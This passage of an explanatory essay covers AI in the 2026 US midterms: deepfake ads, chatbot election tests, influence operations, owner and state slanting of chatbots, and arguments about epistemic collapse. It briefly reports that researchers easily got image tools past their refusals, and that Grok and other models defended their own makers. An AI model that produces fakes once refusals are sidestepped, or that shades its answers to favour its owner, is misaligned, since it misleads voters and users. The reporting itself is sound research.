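All these counts are too low. Researchers at the project look for disclaimers, follow news reports, and check ads that seem to contain AI visuals. They can easily miss an ad with an AI-written script or an ordinary-looking synthetic crowd. In May they had only just started checking the ads themselves, so some of the growth by September reflects a more thorough search. News reports disproportionately cover outrageous ads, so the sample probably overrepresents them too.

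The dollar figures can make spending on deepfakes of opponents look larger than it was, because they estimate the cost of running every ad with any AI in it. An ad with a synthetic handshake counts in full, just as a deepfake of an opponent does. The sums are also modest by the standards of American campaign spending. Advertisers spent over $112 million on the Texas Senate race alone in less than three weeks of September, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026).

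Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, attributes the party gap to Republicans' more favourable view of AI. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology points to the Trump administration's regular use of AI images, which made the practice seem normal. But in a poll that Greenwood cites, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said.

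The law did little to stop fabricated media in elections. Thirty states require some kind of disclaimer on AI content in political ads, but federal law does not. Texas bans political deepfakes only in the 30 days before an election, which leaves months for them to circulate. In July 2026 a senator introduced the *AI Ads Act* (2026), which would extend an existing ban on fraudulently posing as a campaign to cover AI-made content. Many states also regulate satire more loosely. When New York Democrats complained that a Republican campaign's AI ad lacked the required label, the Republican candidate replied that the ad was satire.

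### The deepfakes of James Talarico

The best-known target was James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. In March the Republicans' Senate campaign committee ran an ad in which an AI-made Talarico read out posts the real Talarico had written. In June a conservative group, Citizens for Sanity, released six AI ads over several days. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) describes one in which he wears a dress and sings a parody of "My Favorite Things" about changing children's gender. Talarico had said he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. In another ad he rolls out a welcome mat at the border for armed, tattooed men, though he had called for a lock on the door as well as a welcome mat.

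His opponent, Ken Paxton, later ran an ad in which a synthetic Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers a monologue on God and gender. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* reports that the ad stitched the speech together from real remarks, changing some of the wording and dropping some of the context. Politicians have long quoted opponents unfairly, but this ad made Talarico appear to say the altered words himself.

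These ads fit neither side's expectations very well. The forecasts for 2024 were mostly about fakes that would pass as genuine, and few viewers can have thought that a Senate candidate had really filmed the song. But the sceptics' argument about demand doesn't quite apply either, because a group that buys advertising can show a fake to people who never looked for one. Kapoor and Narayanan's point about cost also looks weaker. Adrian Shelley of the campaign group Public Citizen told Tuquero that such scenes would once have required a full movie studio. The sceptics can still argue that votes are hard to change by any means.

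An ad might also work on people who know it is fake. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that watching a public figure do something bad can leave negative feelings even after the viewer recognises the footage as synthetic. If so, a disclaimer would remove the false belief but not all of the negative feelings.

Talarico won, and in late November NPR reported that the AI-made ads had not swayed voters. That may be right, but his victory is poor evidence for it. The ads could have cut his margin from five points to three, for example, which would mean they moved many votes without electing Paxton. They could just as well have helped Talarico by making Paxton look dishonest.

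The result doesn't settle the question because too much else was going on. Paxton had faced legal and ethical accusations for decades. Talarico and his allies had spent nearly $30 million on advertising between the May runoff and early September, while groups supporting Paxton had spent less than $3 million (Fortune, 2026). Talarico also made the deepfakes a campaign issue. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical* (Shuham, 2026) describes a reply in which he walks past television sets playing the attack ads and denies their claims one by one. Another of his ads was labeled "Made by humans, not AI." Even a perfect estimate of the change in his support would therefore combine the effect of the fakes with the effect of his response.

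A randomised experiment could separate these. Researchers could show some Texans the AI ad, others a conventional attack ad built on the same quotations, and the rest an unrelated ad, then ask how they would vote. Comparing the AI ad with the unrelated one would show whether it works, and comparing it with the conventional ad would show whether AI adds anything. The second comparison is more useful because a campaign without AI would still run attack ads. A fourth group could see the AI ad followed by Talarico's reply. To measure the effect on actual votes, a sponsor could run the ad in randomly selected districts and compare their results with those in the other districts, though detecting a small effect would require a large number of districts.

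According to Lempinen (2024), campaigns already spend millions of dollars on experiments with their ads, partly because even experienced consultants can't reliably tell which ones work. This is a reason to discount both the strategists who told Reuters that the AI ads appeared to be effective (The Express Tribune, 2026) and those who expected the ads to backfire. The sponsors may have run such experiments privately, but they have little reason to publish the results.

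### What chatbots would make, and what an Iranian operation published

Anonymous chatbot users don't have to worry about their reputation as campaigns do. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, tested what the main AI tools would do for such users between February and August 2026. Drawing on the social media feeds of people who deny election results, its researchers put false claims about rigged machines and mass fraud to six chatbots. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that all six declined to endorse the claims, even under pressure. They made smaller mistakes, however. Claude correctly rejected the idea that someone could rig an election by bribing one worker, but wrongly added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present.

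ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reached a similar result with different prompts. No model affirmed misleading claims more than 4% of the time, although Gemini gave vague or hedging answers to 18% of them and Meta's Muse Spark to 22%. This is good news for voters who ask a chatbot about a rumour. Early forecasts rarely mentioned that AI might correct false beliefs on a large scale.

Every tool that the Brennan researchers tried produced convincing false visual content, such as a person stuffing a stack of ballots into a drop box, or an official-looking memo about millions of ineligible voters. Some refusals were easy to get around. A tool from the video company Runway replaced the ballots in one scene with ordinary mail, but Gemini put them back on request. When the researchers repeated the tests in October, Gemini had stopped placing a visible watermark on its images, and Meta's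 chatbot made a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April. ChatGPT had improved, and now answered such requests with obvious cartoons. The tests show that fakes are easy to make, but they didn't measure how many people made them or whether anyone believed them.

An Iranian influence operation that OpenAI disclosed in October got further in reaching readers. Influence operations are covert, organised attempts to shape public opinion, often by a state. The operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles, and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Legitimate outlets published some of the stories because they read as authentic, according to Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University.

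Many earlier operations failed because their fake accounts often attracted hardly any real followers. This method avoids that problem. A story in a local paper can reach the paper's readers, including people who would never look for propaganda, and it benefits from the paper's reputation. That makes it harder for sceptics to dismiss than more bots. But a published story may have very few readers, and no one has reported that these stories changed anyone's opinion.

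### Dismissing real evidence as fake

Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Axios that he worries less about people being duped than about bad actors dismissing something real as a deepfake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. Liars can benefit from it even if nobody makes a fake, as long as the public knows that good fakes exist, which it does. In a Marist survey from March 2026, cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 85% of Americans expected AI-made political content to spread misinformation about the midterms.

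In August 2024, Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was AI-generated. Thousands of people had been there, and many had filmed it, so the claim was easy to refute. Such a claim is harder to refute when there is only one recording and no other witnesses.

The best experimental evidence is from Schiff, Schiff and Bueno's *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). In five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned of real political scandals and then read various replies the politician might have given. Falsely calling the story misinformation won back more support than apologising or saying nothing. This tactic worked when people had only read about the scandal, but largely failed when they had seen it on video.

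That exception was reassuring at the time, but the experiments took place before anyone could cheaply generate realistic video. Viewers who have since watched a synthetic Talarico sing may find it easier to believe that a genuine clip is fake, and nobody has yet published a repeat of the test under these conditions. Checking the clip with a chatbot may not help, because most of the chatbots in the Brennan study could not identify AI-made images, including some they had generated themselves. California now requires AI companies to offer free public tools for detecting synthetic media, but the chatbots still failed when the researchers retested them after the law took effect.

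Doubt about recordings also protects the people they would damage. If Slovak voters had assumed that any damaging recording released two days before an election was probably fake, the clip of Šimečka would have done him little harm, but the same assumption would also have protected him if the clip had been real.

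## Who controls the information, and whether shared knowledge could collapse

Someone who doubts a recording has to check it with another source, and many people now ask a chatbot. Several groups can influence the answer. Developers train the chatbot's model on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, so anyone who publishes enough text can affect its answers. The developers then train the model further to give the answers they prefer, and their government may forbid some answers. The developers also write a system prompt, which is instructions that the model receives before each conversation and users don't normally see.

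### What owners can change

The system prompt is the easiest of these to change, because the company only has to edit text. In 2025 a user asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation. It answered "misinformation and disinformation", and Musk promised to "fix that by morning". Grok then named low fertility rates instead, in line with Musk's own views, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

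The New York Times checked whether this was part of a pattern. Its reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*). Fortune (2025) reported that one set of instructions from July 2025 told Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased. Musk could change what Grok told people overnight, but not always in the direction he wanted. According to FlowingData (2025), xAI's updates had by 11 July moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, but to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues.

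Some changes were easy to notice, as when Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations in May 2025. xAI blamed an unauthorised edit and promised to publish its system prompts, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Published prompts help outsiders spot similar edits, but they contain no information about training. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Grok's answers about abortion changed considerably between two releases, and that nobody outside xAI could tell whether the company had intended the change.

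Training can give a model a slant too small to see in any one conversation. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, used 25 different prompts to have 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and measured whether each company's models went easier on their own maker than on the others. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI did, while those from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no such tendency. On a scale where 0 means no favouritism and 1 means always defending the maker and always condemning its rivals, xAI's models scored 0.15. In one of the most extreme examples, Grok 4.3 read a blog post about Grok consulting Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza, then advised the user to change nothing and praised xAI's transparency.

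Finke and Casper could not tell whether the companies intended this. A company can also do well on one test of fairness and badly on another. Anthropic reported scoring 94% on its own test of political even-handedness, according to Fortune (2026), but a test of balance between parties would not detect leniency towards Anthropic.

### State censorship and state media

China's government makes AI companies responsible for censoring their own models. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require the models to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment before releasing a model to the public. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while the other five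 refused less than 3% of the time.

Some answers were worse than refusals, because a user who gets a refusal can at least see that something is missing. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

Two results suggest that Chinese companies restrict their models' answers deliberately, and that the models didn't simply learn from text that was already censored. Switching a model's questions from Chinese to English made much less difference than switching from a Chinese model to a foreign one, and the gap between Chinese and foreign models shrank on less sensitive topics. However, Pan and Xu caution that a comparison of this kind can't prove that the rules caused the refusals.

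A government can also influence models built by developers it has no power over. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched a large public collection of training text for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would miss most of the material.

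To test the effect of such text, the researchers further trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on scripted articles. Almost 80% of the time, a version trained on 6,400 articles answered questions about China more favourably to the government than the original did. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original answered that it was, while a version trained on 64,000 articles answered that China was a democracy.

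Commercial models' answers are consistent with training on the same material. Raters compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions that were not about China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time, as expected by chance. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language, the less press freedom a country had, the more the local language tended to produce flattering answers about its government. Messing, a co-author of the study, later repeated the main tests on newer models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and this favouritism, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

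The Llama experiment shows cause and effect in one small model. Outsiders can only infer the cause in commercial models, because they cannot retrain those models without the state's articles and compare the results.

Chinese officials presumably wrote most of this material for human readers. The Russian Pravda network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently mainly to get them into training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how one developer responded by filtering propaganda out of its Russian-language text. The network's size is better evidence of its operators' intent than of their success.

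State media also reach users when a chatbot searches the web for an answer. Among the news outlets covered by *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026), state-controlled media received 16.7% of AI systems' citations when the question was in a country's own language, and 6.0% when it was in English. Readers can see a citation and judge its source, but when a model has learned a claim from an article in training, its answer doesn't show where the claim came from.

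### How far a slanted chatbot moves its users

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave each of 299 American Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot without saying which. Participants played the role of a mayor dividing a budget between education, welfare, public safety and veterans, and could revise it after discussing it with the chatbot. Democrats who talked to the conservative version moved about 8.4% of the budget from education and welfare to public safety and veterans. Republicans who talked to the liberal version moved the same amount the other way.

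Those are large changes, but the participants had no real budget to defend, and about half of them asked the chatbot for its opinion. A chatbot may also have some effect without a hidden agenda. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* reports a Yale-led study in which accurate AI summaries of historical events shifted readers' opinions through framing. The shifts were modest, but the researchers thought they could add up in people who often ask chatbots for facts.

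It is unclear how much warnings help. In Fisher and colleagues' study, people who noticed the slant were influenced as much as those who didn't. The Star's *AI can sway your opinion, even when you know it's biased* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty with an AI's help, and moved towards its position even after a warning. But when researchers told Americans that ChatGPT was biased against their own party, its persuasive effect fell by 28%, according to *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 people. People may discount a chatbot more when they think it is biased against their side than when they think it is merely imperfect.

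### Suppliers and small groups

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that persuasive AI could give its suppliers power even if every user had equal access, because suppliers decide which positions their models will argue for. Suppose a company wants to build a data centre beside a town, and the company and the residents use the same chatbot to write to local councillors. If the chatbot makes the company's case in full but hedges the residents' case, the residents are at a disadvantage. Suppliers can't avoid this power altogether, since any policy on what a model will argue for favours somebody.

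Hackenburg and colleagues also give the opposite argument, that cheap, skilled advocacy could help small charities and grassroots campaigners compete with richer rivals. The residents could never have afforded a lobbying firm, so even a chatbot that hedges might leave them better off.

Both arguments can be right. AI could narrow the gap between the residents and the company while making both of them depend on the supplier. The harder it is to switch suppliers, the more that dependence matters. The 2025 persuasion experiments showed that a campaign can already run a persuasive model on a laptop, so no supplier can easily silence it. Suppliers have more power over people who just ask whichever chatbot is on their phone. Finke and Casper's results show that some models favour their makers' reputations, but nobody has yet documented a supplier tilting a real political contest in this way.

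### The argument for epistemic collapse

A biased source does limited damage if people can check it against others. The argument for epistemic collapse is that AI could gradually remove the means of checking. As fakes and machine-made text multiply, people stop trusting openly available information and turn to a few AI systems to sort through it. Their own skills decline from lack of practice, and independent sources decline as they lose readers. Eventually nobody can tell when the AI systems are wrong, or when someone is using them to mislead. Hendrycks and colleagues sketched an early version of this argument in 2023, and *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) works out several of the steps in more detail. It uses "epistemic agent" to mean an AI system that seeks out or produces knowledge without constant human direction, and so changes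 what everyone else can know.

There is good evidence that AI-written text is becoming more common. Finke and Casper cite estimates that 9% of online news articles were at least partly written by AI, and that at least 30% of new web pages in Google's results contain substantial AI text. These figures don't measure how many people read the text, and much of it may be accurate. It would be more useful to measure how much of what people read is both AI-written and false.

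The evidence of growing distrust is weaker. PoliticsHome reported a British poll for the fact-checking charity Full Fact in which four in five adults were concerned about political misinformation. Of those, 42% said it had reduced their confidence that elections are free and fair, which is about a third of all adults. But the question covered misinformation of every kind, and one poll can't show a trend. Researchers could look for one by showing people a mixture of true and false reports every year. If people began to reject the true reports as often as the false ones, they would be losing the ability to tell them apart, which is worse than becoming more sceptical.

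Many people already get information from chatbots, but it is not clear that they do so because they distrust other sources. Convenience would explain it just as well, and if convenience is enough, people could come to depend on AI without losing trust in the news. A long-running survey could test whether people who lose trust in news later use chatbots more. Usage records could show how often people open the sources a chatbot cites.

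Marchal and colleagues worry that relying on AI could weaken people's reasoning. A system that answers questions before anyone asks them might also make people less curious and less likely to notice what they don't know. They cite early studies of critical thinking, but a lasting loss of skill would take years to appear. One test would be to give a random half of a large group free use of a chatbot for a year, then ask everyone to check claims without it. Independent sources of information are already declining. Evidence submitted to the UK Parliament describes shrinking public service media and a collapse of local news, although local papers were closing long before ChatGPT. Tracking the number of journalists who do original reporting in each region would show whether the decline is getting faster.

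In the last step, errors go uncorrected. Marchal and colleagues imagine an AI agent that reads a fictional story about a company's coming collapse and reports it as news. Other agents repeat the report, so it seems to have several independent sources, and some might even make trades that help cause the collapse. AI-written reference works create a similar risk. Grok generated all of xAI's Grokipedia, an encyclopedia launched in October 2025 (*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, 2026). Another company's model that learned from it could repeat Grok's mistakes and seem to confirm them.

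Models trained on similar data for similar purposes may also make the same mistakes, which Marchal and colleagues call homogenisation. The slant that Waight and colleagues found in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models shows that this can happen. But users and journalists quickly spotted the changes to Grok, so people still challenge at least the more obvious kinds of control. Researchers could track how long false claims persist in chatbots' answers, and whether models from different companies share errors more often than they used to.

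Homogenisation could cause a somewhat different problem from the usual picture of epistemic collapse, in which people can't agree on facts. If everyone relied on similar models, they might agree on the same false beliefs. A poll showing agreement about the facts would therefore be reassuring only if people had formed their beliefs from separate sources.

A long chain is also less likely than any of its parts. If each of five steps had a 60% chance of following from the one before, all five would happen about 8% of the time. The real probability may be higher, since some steps could be skipped and others could reinforce each other. An AI supplier that deliberately misled its users could do harm long before the chain was complete.

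In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, think and take part. As AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes, and people could permanently lose influence over their future without any machine seizing power. A public that understood events only through AI would find it harder to notice this loss or organise against it. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), Bales suggests another route to catastrophe, in which disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment and other harms worsen one another until together they cause one. Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate, and deliberately focuses on AI's harms rather than its benefits.

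### Objections and replies

People have often feared new media more than they needed to. In 1938, American newspapers reported mass panic over a radio play about a Martian invasion, though few listeners had panicked. But some fears about radio were justified. In Rwanda in 1994, the station RTLM urged listeners to kill Tutsis. The danger there came from extremists controlling a trusted medium, so past media panics give more reason to doubt that shared knowledge will collapse than to ignore who controls AI systems.

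Trust also varies too much between countries for technology to be the main explanation. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 67% of Finns said they trusted most news most of the time, compared with 22% of Greeks. People in both countries use much the same apps. Greeks also still agree on enough to hold elections and change governments. People worried about collapse can reply that low trust leaves a country more exposed to the next shock. Still, the comparison suggests that good institutions can protect a society from a bad information environment.

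Competition between AI companies should also help. A user who suspects Grok of defending xAI can ask Gemini, and most companies would gladly expose a rival's bias. Competition can counter bias that comes from an owner's instructions, provided that people compare answers. It works less well against bias from bad training data, because rival models learned from much of the same web. Messing found that, on China's leaders and institutions, every current model tested gave more pro-government answers in Chinese than in English.

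Chatbots also correct false beliefs. In the experiment on warnings, researchers told ChatGPT to be truthful while arguing people out of economic misconceptions, and it succeeded with supporters of both parties. Marchal and colleagues expect that future systems could check politicians' claims in real time, or tell a customer when a financial adviser has a conflict of interest. Forecasts of decline that leave out this benefit are too pessimistic, but the benefit depends on the chatbot being right. Listeners in the 2026 persuasion experiments were poor at spotting false claims, so somebody other than the user has to test the models for accuracy in every language.

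### What the 2026 Demos report recommends

The Demos report, published in January 2026, is about crises in general, but its proposals are also relevant to most of the steps towards collapse. Seger writes that the experts found no single solution, and warns against symbolic gestures such as taking government announcements off X. The table lists the experts' seven areas for action and what each would mainly protect.

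| Area for action | What it would mainly protect |
|---|---|
| Local and regional news | Independent sources that people can check AI answers against |
| Media and information literacy | People's own skill at judging claims |
| Digital signatures and watermarks | Trust in genuine material when fakes are common |
| Cybersecurity and digital infrastructure | The records and channels people need to check a claim |
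| AI risk management | The reliability of the AI systems people depend on |
| Crisis protocols for online platforms | The public, from fakes that spread in an emergency |
| Government preparedness | Trust in official information when people need it quickly |

The case for faster official information rests on what happened after a violent attack in Southport in 2024. The authorities were slow to release details, false stories about the attacker's identity spread in the meantime, and riots followed. None of this required AI, so better preparation would be worthwhile even if fears about AI prove exaggerated.

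Local news may be the most versatile of the seven, because a reporter who attends the council meeting can contradict a deepfake, a slanted chatbot or an honest mistake. It would help much less with a chatbot's Chinese-language answers about Beijing. Only AI risk management deals directly with the AI systems, and none of the seven headings mentions competition between AI companies or limits on what an owner may change. Yet an owner's power of that kind is the danger in the report's scenario about foreign-controlled digital infrastructure.
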